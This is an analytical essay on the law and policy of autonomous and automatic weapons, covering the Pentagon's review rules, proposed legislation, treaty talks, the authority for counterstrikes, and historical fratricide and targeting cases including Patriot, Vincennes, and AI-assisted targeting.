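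Much of this is reasonable. If one base has already shown that a turret is safe, another shouldn't have to spend months showing it again, and slow approval can leave people exposed to drones. But a reviewer who refuses must justify the decision in writing and send it to a task force whose job is to get counter-drone weapons into use, so doubtful cases may tend to get approved. For a turret that is exempt from senior review, these faster checks may be the only ones before it reaches a base. However, the memo concerns weapons that stop drones, so it doesn't speed up approval of a gun that fires at the people who launched them. According to the Pentagon's October 2 announcement, the memo also doesn't change existing policies on the operational use of counter-drone weapons.

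Senior review has its own staffing problem. For weapons that use AI, the reviewers must confirm that plans match the Pentagon's strategy for responsible AI. The congressional watchdog GAO found that the office that has overseen responsible AI since 2022 had filled only 3 of its 10 positions by February 2026 (reported in Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*).

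### What Congress would exempt

The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, would write a review process into law. The under secretary for research would lead the review, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs would be consulted before fielding. An approval would last three years.

The bill is stricter than the directive in some ways, but its exemption for interception is wider. It covers operator-supervised weapons that engage materiel targets "to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks." It omits the directive's phrase "for local defense" and its list of protected bases and platforms. The bill would therefore exempt a supervised gun protecting an unstaffed radar station, and a supervised space-based interceptor whether or not the country it defends counts as an installation.

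Whether the bill exempts counterstrikes near a base would depend entirely on the meaning of "to intercept," which is as open to dispute in the bill as in the directive. Coons and Reed also copied the directive's exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles without adding the limits it lacks.

| Weapon | 2012 directive | 2023 directive | Coons-Reed bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun defending an occupied base | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
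| Interceptor 20 km from the base | Unclear | Exempt | Exempt |
| Howitzer firing automatically at a point of origin | Review | Review | Review |
| Automatic jammer | Exempt | Exempt | Possibly review |
| Supervised space-based interceptor | Probably review | Probably review | Exempt |

It is unclear whether the jammer would be exempt, because Coons and Reed left out the exemption for non-lethal, non-kinetic force. They did exempt unarmed platforms and non-lethal cyber capabilities, and the Pentagon might argue that a jammer belongs in one of those categories.

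An exemption would also free weapons from more requirements under the U.S. Senate bill than it does under the current directive. The directive still requires exempt weapons to allow appropriate human judgment and go through rigorous testing. The bill would exempt them from its requirements for testing, monitoring and a way to switch the weapon off. The Pentagon could keep those requirements in its own policy, but it could also drop them without breaking this law. A separate ban on autonomous weapons using lethal force without appropriate human judgment would still apply to exempt weapons.

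Human-authorized counterstrikes might get more scrutiny under Coons and Reed's bill, which would require review of "artificial intelligence capabilities" as well as weapons. Software that recommends which launcher to hit seems to be such a capability. The directive exempts a semi-autonomous weapon no matter how much the operator relies on such software. But the bill also has an exception for autonomous and semi-autonomous systems that aren't weapons, which could cover the same software. Congress would need to settle which provision takes precedence.

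Parts of the bill resemble provisions in the Senate's version of the fiscal 2027 defense authorization bill, the annual law that sets military policy. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) covers the committee's approval of the rules. According to NOTUS, the defense bill would forbid the military to let AI decide on a nuclear launch, to use AI to track constitutionally protected groups in the US, or to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment." Coons and Reed proposed three very similar prohibitions. The defense bill would also put some of the directive's testing rules into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress.

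O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, reported that Senator Mark Kelly had added a provision to keep people in authority over lethal force. The provision would matter more for counterstrikes than for interception, since shooting down a rocket doesn't normally kill anyone. But it might not stop an automatic howitzer. NOTUS pointed out that the Senate's text doesn't define human judgment, and the Pentagon could argue that senior officials had exercised it when they approved the weapon.

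### Treaty proposals

Treaty proposals mostly sort autonomous weapons by what they attack and how well people control them. In its 2021 position, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects people cannot predict well enough. For the rest, it proposed human supervision, a way to switch the weapon off, and limits on targets, area, duration and scale. For example, the limits could allow only targets that are military by nature, or allow use only where there are no civilians.

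A gun that shoots down rockets over a remote base fits these limits well, but a turret defending Kyiv fits them less well because civilians live under its line of fire. The ICRC's approach doesn't necessarily rule out an automatic counterstrike. A howitzer is military by nature, so automatic fire at one might be acceptable in an empty desert if its crew didn't count as the target, but it would not be acceptable in a town.

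China's 2022 working paper for the UN talks divided autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" ones. It listed five features of unacceptable weapons: they are lethal, work without human control for the whole task, can't be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways people don't expect. If a weapon needs all five to be unacceptable, almost no real weapon qualifies. Phalanx has an off switch, and an automatic howitzer could have one too, so both would fall outside the category.

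The UN expert group's 2025 draft described an autonomous weapon as one that can identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention in those tasks. Phalanx in automatic mode meets that description. The draft included limits on targets, duration and area, much like the ICRC's. It also relied on "context-appropriate" human judgment and control, which is about as flexible as the Pentagon's wording. The group's mandate covers "lethal" autonomous weapons, so a government could also argue that it excludes a gun aimed only at rockets.

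On November 21, 2026, after 13 years of talks, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to give experts two years to write international rules on autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reported that the governments had not decided whether the rules would be legally binding. The United States had proposed spending five years on a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

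## Who authorizes counterstrikes, and how those decisions have gone

An American unit under mortar fire can shell the mortar without asking Washington, but bombing a militia's warehouses three days after the attack on al-Asad required an order from the president. The difference comes from rules of engagement, the orders that state when, against whom and on whose authority forces may fire. These rules are separate from Directive 3000.09, which governs which weapons the Pentagon may develop and field.

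### Self-defense in the US rules

The US military's standing rules date from 2005, and the Department of Defense (2023) released a partly censored copy. The rules let forces fire in self-defense after a hostile act or a demonstration of hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or other people and property they have orders to protect. Hostile intent is a threat of imminent force, though "imminent" "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous." People at any level of command may judge whether a threat is imminent.

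A unit commander always keeps the right, and the duty, to defend the unit and other American forces nearby. This unit self-defense has two limits:

- Necessity: the unit may use force only while the attacker keeps committing hostile acts or showing hostile intent.
- Proportionality: the response may be more intense than the attack, but its nature, duration and scope should not exceed what is required to respond decisively.

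While a mortar team is firing, a commander can order counterfire as unit self-defense. The rules also allow pursuit of attackers who still show hostile intent, as the team arguably does if it drives off to fire from another street. If the team has thrown the mortar into a canal and gone home, self-defense is no longer necessary, and an attack on its depot three days later needs some other authority.

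One such authority is national self-defense, which covers the country, its forces and, in some circumstances, its citizens and their property. The public can't tell which commanders may invoke it because the paragraph listing them is missing from the released copy. Only the president or the defense secretary may authorize the defense of foreign forces or foreign civilians. Senior officials can also declare a force hostile, and troops may then attack it without waiting for it to act. So in an open war, a battery doesn't have to show that the enemy's guns are about to fire again.

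Proportionality has a second meaning in the law of armed conflict, which forbids attacks likely to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. The Department of Defense warns commanders not to confuse this rule with proportionality in self-defense. A modest response, such as four shells in reply to forty, may still be unlawful if the shells land on a crowded street.

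*Rules of Engagement* (2020), a chapter of a US Army legal handbook, lists avoiding unwanted escalation as one purpose of the rules. It describes the danger of American fire forcing a potential opponent into a "self-defense" response. Yet the standing rules encourage de-escalation only when time and circumstances permit, and a superior can never take away a commander's right of unit self-defense. So a president who wants to avoid a war can forbid a raid on a missile depot but can't order a battery under fire not to shoot back.

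Even without software, people can easily read hostile intent too broadly. In Afghanistan, according to Gaston (2017), foreign troops killed civilians who came too close to a convoy, ran away or tended irrigation ditches, because the troops took these as signs of an imminent attack. One investigator called the American use of self-defense and hostile intent "one of the main drivers" of civilian casualties in 2011 and 2012. The Lieber Institute's *Understanding Self-Defense and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2021) blames imprecise definitions in the 2005 rules for leading many soldiers to think that self-defense is the legal basis for using force even in an armed conflict. Military lawyers, including Corn in *Should the Best Offense Ever Be a Good Defense?*, have proposed rewriting the rules.

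### Eisenhower's advance authority for nuclear weapons

A president can also give authority to fire long before anyone attacks. In April 1956 Dwight Eisenhower approved the use of nuclear weapons for air defense without a new presidential order if an attack left no time to get one. Fighters began carrying the Genie, an unguided rocket with a warhead of about 1.5 kilotons, in January 1957. Its explosion would destroy aircraft within a few hundred meters, so a pilot didn't need to hit a Soviet bomber directly.

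Eisenhower was willing to delegate both interception and retaliation in an emergency, but he authorized them separately. He signed a broader authorization in May 1957, and by the end of 1959 a few senior commanders had instructions that let them retaliate for a nuclear attack on the United States if they couldn't reach the president in time. The National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University, has published declassified copies.

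A needless Genie shot would have set off a nuclear weapon over North America, far less harm than the nuclear war that needless retaliation would have started.

A decision made in advance can also go out of date. According to notes of a White House meeting in October 1968, standing instructions called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if an attack came and the president was dead or missing, even if the attack was conventional or accidental. By then the Soviet Union and China were enemies, and they fought on their border a few months later. President Lyndon Johnson approved changes that allowed a more limited response.

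Under predelegation, a human officer still gives the order to fire, but the president weighed the consequences years earlier, without knowing who would attack or why. In that respect, predelegation resembles a rule programmed into a weapon, except that an officer can disobey a bad rule.

### Approved counterfire at Qana and Fakhura

On April 18, 1996, Israeli artillery killed more than 100 civilians in a UN compound at Qana, in southern Lebanon. About 800 people had taken shelter there during an Israeli offensive against Hezbollah. Major General Franklin van Kappen, the UN's military adviser, found that Hezbollah fighters had fired mortars from a spot about 220 m from the center of the compound shortly before the shelling.

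Israeli officers told van Kappen that a radar had located two sources of fire, at 1:52 and 1:58 p.m., and had sent the data automatically to a regional headquarters and an artillery battalion. Staff plotted the points on a map, noticed that one was close to a UN position and checked again. They approved the mission, and the guns opened fire soon after 2 p.m.

Israel blamed the shelling on errors, including a wrong map position for the compound. Van Kappen thought gross technical or procedural errors were an unlikely explanation, partly because the shells had landed in two separate clusters. He also established that an Israeli drone had been in the area at the time, which Israel had denied. Israel denied shelling the compound on purpose. Its chief of staff, Amnon Lipkin-Shahak, told reporters, "I don't see any mistake in judgment."

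The staff at Qana had several minutes and knew that the UN was nearby, so a shortage of time doesn't explain the approval. If Israel's account is right, they relied on a bad map. If van Kappen's suspicion is right, the radar worked and the people were at fault. Either way, Hezbollah's choice of firing position drew Israeli shells toward a crowded shelter, even though people handled every step after the radar report.

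Israeli troops in Jabalia, in northern Gaza, came under mortar fire on January 6, 2009. By Israel's account, the fire lasted about an hour and came from a spot about 80 m from a UN school, where more than 1,300 people were sheltering. Two independent sources confirmed the location, and the troops fired back four 120 mm mortar rounds, using the most accurate weapon they had available. The rounds hit al-Fakhura Street, beside the school, and a family's yard.

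A UN fact-finding mission led by the judge Richard Goldstone counted at least 35 dead. It found inconsistencies in Israel's account but accepted that militants might have fired from the area. It still condemned Israel's use of mortars there. The mission recognized that armies can face real dilemmas over proportionality but did not consider this case to be one.

The second source at Fakhura strengthened the evidence that someone had fired from that spot, but did not show who was in the street. An officer who asks only whether the coordinate is right will approve such a mission whenever the radar works properly.

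### Yeonpyeong and the border exchange of 2015

North Korea began shelling the South Korean island of Yeonpyeong at 2:34 p.m. on November 23, 2010, after a South Korean firing exercise in waters that both countries claim. It fired about 170 rounds in two barrages and killed two marines and two civilians. The marines on the island took 13 minutes to fire back.

The marines' counterfire radar failed to locate the guns during the first barrage, so the marines fired 50 shells at a North Korean position whose coordinates they already had, though it wasn't necessarily one of the guns shelling them. The radar found the guns during the second barrage, and the marines fired 30 more shells at about 3:25 p.m. An automatic system that waited for a point of origin would have had no target for most of an hour, while the human crew had one at once.

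South Korea also considered using fighter jets it already had in the air. Robert Gates, then the US defense secretary, wrote in his memoir *Duty* that Seoul's original plans to retaliate with aircraft and artillery seemed "disproportionately aggressive." American officials spent days on the phone urging restraint, and South Korea did not bomb. The marines could return artillery fire quickly as an act of local defense, but an air strike would have been a larger step, and officials in both governments had time to object to it.

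The South Korean public thought the reply had been too weak and too slow, and the defense minister resigned. The next minister, Kim Kwan-jin, told troops to shoot first and report afterward. This predelegation, a response to a political failure, let officers on the border make a decision that could start a war.

On August 20, 2015, South Korea's radar picked up a single small shell at 3:53 p.m. Tensions were already high because mines had maimed two South Korean soldiers earlier that month and the South had resumed loudspeaker broadcasts across the border. South Korean officers first had to consider whether the radar track was false. At 4:12 the South detected three more rounds, and it said soldiers had also noticed the firing. At 5:04 it fired 29 artillery shells in response at an area about 500 m north of the border.

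North Korea denied firing and accused the South of inventing the attack. Nobody was hurt. The North put its front-line troops on a war footing and gave the South 48 hours to turn off the loudspeakers, but negotiators met before the deadline and reached a deal on August 25.

In the 52 minutes after the second detection, the South had time to compare the radar data with what its soldiers had noticed. It also chose to fire at an area near the border instead of searching for the gun, which made deaths less likely. If an automatic system had fired in response to the first radar track and that track had been false, North Korea's denial would have been true.

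### Twelve weeks of interception in the Red Sea

On October 19, 2023, the destroyer USS *Carney* shot down four cruise missiles and 15 drones over about 10 hours, according to a later Navy count. The Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen, had launched them, apparently at Israel. In November the Houthis began attacking merchant ships, and American, British and French warships kept shooting down what they could.

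President Biden authorized strikes on Yemen on January 11, 2024, 84 days after the *Carney*'s first engagement. The United States and its allies had issued a public warning on January 3. On January 9, US and British forces shot down 18 drones and three missiles launched in one attack. The UN Security Council demanded on January 10 that the Houthis stop. The next day, American and British forces hit more than 60 targets, including launch sites, radars and weapons stores.

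Crews could make some lethal decisions without the president. On December 31, Houthi boats attacked the container ship *Maersk Hangzhou* and fired on the US Navy helicopters that came to help. The helicopter crews fired back and sank three of the four boats, killing their crews. The people under fire made this counterstrike in self-defense, within seconds or minutes. Unlike a missile store in Yemen, the men in the boats were visible and still shooting.

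Because of the long delay, Biden had a real choice in January between striking and continuing to intercept. The strikes did not stop the Houthis, who hit the *Gibraltar Eagle*, an American-owned cargo ship, with a missile on January 15 and continued their attacks for months. US forces later also struck missiles they judged were about to be launched. Critics could fairly say the delay gave the Houthis 12 weeks to hide and disperse their weapons, though a strike in October would have come before the attacks on shipping had shown what the Houthis intended.

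### Choosing a smaller response, or none

Iran launched more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel on the night of April 13, 2024, two weeks after an Israeli strike killed Iranian officers at a consular building in Damascus. Israel said it and its partners had stopped 99% of them. A few ballistic missiles hit an air base, and falling debris badly injured a seven-year-old girl.

Israel's leaders considered striking back immediately. Biden urged Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu to "take the win," according to American officials, and Israel waited. On April 19 it responded with a small strike that damaged the radar of an air defense battery near Isfahan. Israel didn't publicly claim the strike, Iran played it down, and neither side struck the other's territory again for several months.

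The interceptions left Netanyahu with few casualties to avenge. The delay allowed the government to pick a target that showed what Israel could reach without forcing Iran to reply. A system programmed to respond in proportion would have had trouble with this attack, because a proportionate counterstrike would have been massive if based on the number of missiles launched but almost nothing if based on the damage.

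On June 23, 2025, Iran fired 14 missiles at Al Udeid Air Base in Qatar, a day after American bombers hit Iranian nuclear sites. Patriot crews had about two minutes to intercept them, according to General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs. President Trump announced that the crews had shot down 13, thanked Iran for giving early notice and ordered no counterstrike. That evening he announced a ceasefire between Israel and Iran.

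Trump had said that the fourteenth missile was heading somewhere harmless, but the Pentagon later confirmed that one had hit the base, where satellite pictures showed a damaged communications dome. Nobody died, so the error probably made no difference. Radar had tracked 14 real missiles, and the country that launched them admitted it. An automatic counterstrike would therefore have responded to a real attack and targeted the right country, but it would also have removed the chance to end the exchange that night.

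Restraint delayed further conflict in both cases but did not bring lasting peace. Israel and Iran fought a 12-day war in June 2025, and the United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026.

These cases can't show how often human approval works. They are famous because something went badly wrong or war seemed close, and armies fire many routine counterfire missions that nobody investigates.

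### When approval becomes a formality

*Automation bias* is the tendency to trust a machine's advice over other evidence. The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured it in 1999 with students in a simple flight simulator. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid noticed 59% of the events it failed to flag, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. When the aid gave wrong advice, about 65% followed it, even though their gauges showed it was wrong.

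Military reviewers have more training than students, and more at stake. But if they also caught only 35% of a machine's mistakes, the threshold for automatic fire on a town in the earlier model would fall only from 99.5% to 98.6% when little is lost by waiting, but from 83% to 64% when the launcher is about to fire again. A mediocre reviewer is therefore worth keeping when there is time for review, but much harder to justify when another launch is imminent.

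Time pressure can reduce review to almost nothing. +972 Magazine reported that Lavender, an Israeli program, marked about 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each before approving a strike. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites the officers' estimate that 10% of the names were wrong, which would be about 3,700 people. According to +972, reviewers mostly used the 20 seconds to confirm that the target was a man. Spending longer on that check would have caught few of the errors. The Israeli military disputes parts of this reporting.

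American forces have also used AI to recommend targets. Kane and Chaudhry report that Central Command used Maven, a targeting program that included Anthropic's Claude, to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* confirmed that the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, later swore in a court declaration that AI had helped forces use over 2,000 munitions on 2,000 targets in 96 hours. Most were targets in a planned offensive rather than launchers that had just fired, but the same people and software can approve both.

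A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds. Whether that pace amounts to rubber-stamping depends on how many people share the work. The table shows how many reviewers would have to be working at any moment to give each target one person's attention for the stated time. Project Maven has given 5,000 targets a day as its recent pace, and intelligence officials have announced a goal of 1,000 an hour.

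| Targets | 20 seconds each | 20 minutes each | 2 hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 in a day | 1 | 14 | 84 |
| 5,000 in a day | 2 | 70 | 417 |
| 1,000 in an hour | 6 | 334 | 2,000 |

A large headquarters could spend 20 minutes reviewing each of 1,000 targets a day, but it could hardly do so for 1,000 an hour. The Pentagon hasn't published how long its reviewers spent or how many recommendations they rejected, so the pace alone doesn't prove that approval in the Iran campaign was a formality.

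Reviewers had good reason to be skeptical. In Army tests, Maven correctly identified objects 60% of the time, and human analysts 84%. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) adds that Maven's accuracy fell to 30% in snow. Those tests predate the war, and the software may have improved a great deal since.

The worst known mistake of the campaign, a strike on a school in Minab that killed 156 people, seems to have had more ordinary causes. Kane and Chaudhry attribute it to outdated intelligence and databases that didn't share information. Just Security cites reporting that commanders bypassed warnings about the old intelligence, though the Pentagon has not publicly completed its investigation. If the reporting is right, someone had enough information to refuse the strike, as the Israeli staff did at Qana.

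Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not ensure control over decisions made with AI, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). Senators have proposed several bills that require human judgment, but Just Security notes that they don't settle how much time, information and independence a reviewer needs. Official standards elsewhere don't specify this either. Britain asks for "appropriate human oversight," and NATO for "appropriate levels of judgment and care," according to The Cove, an Australian Army website.

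An army could measure how well its reviewers catch bad targets. In exercises, trainers could mix 100 bad targets in with the real ones, such as a false radar track or a launcher parked beside a clinic, and count how many the officers reject. Kane and Chaudhry recommend experiments on how closely operators check recommendations at wartime speed. If a reviewer rejects only 2 of the 100 rather than 80, the review is more a delay than a safeguard. The test should include accurately located targets near civilians, since that is the kind that got past the reviewers at Fakhura.

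### The 2026 targeting doctrine

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its joint targeting doctrine, which describes how the services choose and attack targets. The Pentagon hasn't published the text. Bloomberg revealed the change in June, and *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) summarizes Bloomberg's report. Under the existing procedures a human operator starts each action, while the new doctrine anticipates systems in which AI starts some steps and a person supervises. A defense official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI tools do not select and strike targets on their own.

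The doctrine also warns against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight," as quoted in *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* (Wondrasek, 2026). The U.S. Air Force has revised its own targeting manual to match, and its *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026) lists 50 revised definitions and new requirements for limiting civilian harm. In Task & Purpose interviews, retired commanders said the main attraction of AI is faster analysis, and David Deptula, a retired general who planned the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, distinguished AI "supporting the kill chain" from AI "controlling" it.

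Letting software start some steps of a counterstrike could help or hurt the authorizing officer's decision. When a radar detects a launch, software could immediately send a drone to look at the point of origin, search for nearby schools and request data from a second radar, giving the officer better evidence within the same minute. But the software could also pick a battery, compute the aim and clear the airspace, so that the officer receives a finished plan that needs only approval. To refuse it, the officer would have to stop a process already under way, alone and possibly with less time to look at the evidence than anyone else involved.

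According to Kane and Chaudhry, the existing doctrine calls for positive identification of the target, an estimate of civilian harm and a legal review before a commander approves a strike. The new text would change this principle most if it treated any of these steps as complete unless a supervisor objected. Treating silence as approval is tolerable for a request to move a drone, but if applied to an order to fire, it would make the counterstrike automatic. Nothing in Bloomberg's account, as relayed by Amoussou, suggests that the new text goes that far.

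## When automatic defenses hit aircraft and their crews

Automatic interception is easier to accept than an automatic counterstrike partly because a rocket has no one aboard. But a system built to stop munitions can kill people if it mistakes a crewed aircraft for a munition. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aviators. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counted 11 engagements by American Patriot units in that campaign, nine of ballistic missiles and two of friendly aircraft.

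### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. on March 23, 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending toward Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles, and their screen showed the jet as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions) heading straight for them. They sent an IFF ("identification friend or foe") query, a coded signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically, but got no reply. The crew fired, and the missile killed the pilot and navigator.

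The crew had about one minute to decide, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the official inquiry. FlightGlobal put the range at 25 km, so looking outside would not have helped. The inquiry board found that several things had gone wrong at once:

- Patriot's computer recognized anti-radiation missiles by their flight profile and their lack of an IFF reply. The criteria covered many models from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and were so broad that a jet descending to land met them.
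- The Tornado's encrypted transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit didn't display. The battery could also have queried an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, but it didn't have the codes loaded.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. It could reach its headquarters only through a neighboring battery's radio, and saw little of the wider air picture.
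- The crew had trained to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. They had not practiced recognizing false alarms.

The board said that the crew, not the computer, launched the missile. But everything the crew could check indicated a threat. The label was wrong, the transponder was silent, and nobody nearby could tell them that a friendly jet was landing. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that the rules of engagement allowed the shot and that American investigators found no negligence.

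The board also thought that waiting would probably have saved the aircraft, because the computer would have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. In this case, a delay could have helped even without better human judgment, by letting the radar collect more data.

### The F/A-18

Commanders responded to the loss of the Tornado by adding a human step before launch. According to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so none could fire until someone returned it to ready status.

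On April 2, the system reported a ballistic missile near Karbala. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. By Hawley's account, there was no missile, and radar interference had produced a false track. As the interceptor approached the supposed missile's position, it turned on its own seeker and detected an F/A-18. It hit the aircraft and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

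CENTCOM gave a different account, summarized in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). According to CENTCOM, one battery mistook the jet for a missile, and another closer to the front did the same. Their agreement made everyone "increasingly confident," and the command center ordered two missiles launched. The accounts are easier to reconcile if CENTCOM treated the order to ready the launchers as an order to fire, but they still differ on whether anyone decided to shoot.

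In either version, a common safeguard failed. If Hawley is right, the added human step set off the weapon because the officer did not know or had forgotten which mode the batteries were in. If CENTCOM is right, a second sensor gave false reassurance. Requiring two radars to agree works well only when their errors have different causes.

An Army board wanted to reprimand the officer for not stopping the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. CENTCOM said nobody would be disciplined.

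### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defense a substantial success. Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none of those missiles caused damage. The panel blamed the losses of friendly aircraft on three shortfalls. Identification friend or foe (IFF) systems had performed very poorly, as they had in many exercises. Different air defense systems shared too little information, which could leave a battery "very much alone." Patriot's operation was also "largely automatic," with operators trained to trust software designed for heavy missile attacks.

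Iraq fired relatively few missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, more than 4,000 for every ballistic missile that Patriot engaged. With so many friendly flights, even a tiny error rate matters. Patriot made two mistakes, or one per 20,500 sorties, yet only 9 of its 11 engagements, or 82%, were of real missiles. The earlier threshold model, with its invented costs, required 91% certainty to fire automatically near an airline route. With nine real missiles, Patriot would have met that standard only if it had made fewer than one mistake per 45,000 sorties. If Iraq had fired 200 missiles and the mistakes had stayed at two, 99% of engagements would have been of real missiles.

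Hawley traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there are no friendly jets. Patriot works at lower altitudes, and in automatic mode its operators had few chances to influence an engagement once it had started. The Army originally advised against using that mode. Practice changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews had to stop Iraqi Scud missiles that flew too fast for them to control each shot.

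Tests had already shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but Hawley found that the crews' training never included this information. The Army admitted in a briefing, quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), that 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened officers' ability to keep track of other aircraft.

The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control, better IFF, and safe corridors for returning aircraft. The Air Force had already gone further during the war. After the F/A-18 was lost, it forbade Patriot units to fire without its specific approval, even in self-defense. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly to get that approval, so in Hawley's view the order took Patriot out of the fight, though luckily no more ballistic missiles came.

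In the remaining friendly-fire incident that the panel examined, an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and attacked it. The attack resembled a mistaken counterstrike, and no automatic mode caused it.

### When people misread good data

More operator control helps only if operators read their instruments correctly. On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military jets also used. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. Captain Will Rogers ordered them to fire two missiles, which killed all 290 people aboard the airliner.

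Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the US Navy's investigation, compared the crew's reports with data recorded by the ship's Aegis system. The data showed that the airliner had been climbing steadily in its assigned airway and sending a civilian transponder code, but crew members had told Rogers that it was descending and speeding up. One operator had also reported a military code. The operator had left the IFF equipment pointed at the airport, so the code probably came from another aircraft there. Fogarty concluded that crew members under stress had interpreted the data to fit the attack they expected.

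Rogers had less than four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. The Patriot crew had only about a minute before firing at the Tornado, and had worse information than was available on Rogers's ship. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS *Sides*, which was also tracking the airliner, judged that the plane was not a threat. An automatic rule that allowed fire only at descending objects would have prevented the attack on Flight 655, provided it used the Aegis data and not the crew's reports.

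Bad data and bad decisions both contributed when the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired at two Super Hornets returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea early on December 22, 2024. The crew of one jet ejected before the missile hit, and another missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the ship's crew mistook the jets for Houthi cruise missiles. IFF and the data link between ships and aircraft had been failing, and the sailors on duty didn't know IFF wasn't working. The cruiser had also spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group.

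Navy investigators held the captain responsible for the decision to shoot and also found a failure to stop shooting. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that someone in the air radioed, "Stop shooting at us," but the officer overseeing the battle did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. The Navy lost another jet to the same weaknesses almost 20 years after the Defense Science Board asked for better IFF and a better shared air picture.

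### Phalanx accidents

The Phalanx gun has had accidents with both automatic and human-ordered fire. During a 1989 exercise, the gun on USS *El Paso* destroyed a target drone, then fired again at the falling wreckage. Some rounds hit USS *Iwo Jima* and killed an officer. In February 1991, during an Iraqi missile attack off Kuwait, the Phalanx on the frigate USS *Jarrett* was in automatic mode. It fired at chaff, radar-reflecting strips that the battleship USS *Missouri* had launched as a decoy, and four rounds hit the *Missouri*.

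In 1996, the Japanese destroyer *Yūgiri* shot down an American A-6 that was towing a practice target. Both crew members ejected safely. Investigators found that an officer had given the order to fire too early, while the aircraft was still in the gun's path. Switching off automatic fire would not have prevented the accident, but restricting where the gun could point might have.

### Mistaken shots in 2025 and 2026

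Militaries rarely disclose whether a weapon was in automatic mode when it hit the wrong aircraft. None of the following incidents from 2025 and 2026 is a confirmed case of automatic fire.

Three American F-15Es were shot down over Kuwait on March 2, 2026, the third day of the war with Iran, and all six crew members survived. U.S. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait* (2026) blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses," which suggests a missile battery, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported that people familiar with the incident suspected at least one Kuwaiti fighter. If they are right, a pilot presumably fired.

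*Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* (Binnie, 2026) reports that Iranian pilots later claimed on state television that they had caused the confusion by raiding a US base in Kuwait with two F-5s. Iran has an obvious interest in taking credit, but if the story is true, the raid led a defender to destroy three of its ally's jets, more than two old fighters could have expected to shoot down themselves.

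Another American jet, an F-16, crashed near the Strait of Hormuz on December 4, 2026, after several Iranian drone and missile attacks. The pilot survived. In a preliminary assessment, CENTCOM attributed the crash to "incorrect targeting" by another US aircraft, according to *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz* (Pitas and Lang, 2026). CENTCOM's statement did not mention automation. It was unclear whether anything had hit the F-16 directly, according to *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* (Slayton, 2026).

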